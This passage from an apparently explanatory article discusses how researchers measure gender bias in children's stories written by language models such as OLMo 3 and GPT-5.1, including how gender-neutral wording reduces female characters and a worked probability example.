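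Word lists also miss much of the plot. In the stories that Raffini and colleagues read closely, heroines climbed ridges and confronted enemies, but in some stories a man still came to the rescue. Adding "brave" and "determined" to such a story would raise its agentic count without changing who saves whom. Making more of the characters women would not solve this either, because Mickel and colleagues found that models still described women and men differently when women were the majority.

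Gender-neutral wording can remove women from stories. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers encourage it as a way to avoid bias, and argue that it helps explain why so few of the models' talking animals were female. This explanation fits OLMo 3 but not GPT-5.1, which avoided gender less often than people did.

Making characters neutral could still leave children with fewer stories about female characters. In the survey of human writers, 13.4% of the animals were female and 39.8% were male. If an editor made a random 80% of those stories neutral, the shares would fall to 2.7% and 8.0%. A measure based on the ratio of female to male characters would not change, but the chance that a child heard ten stories without a female lead would rise from 24% to 76%.

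Finkley and colleagues recommend that developers distribute genders more evenly among characters instead of avoiding gender. To see whether that works, researchers would have to count all the stories, including those that don't state a gender.
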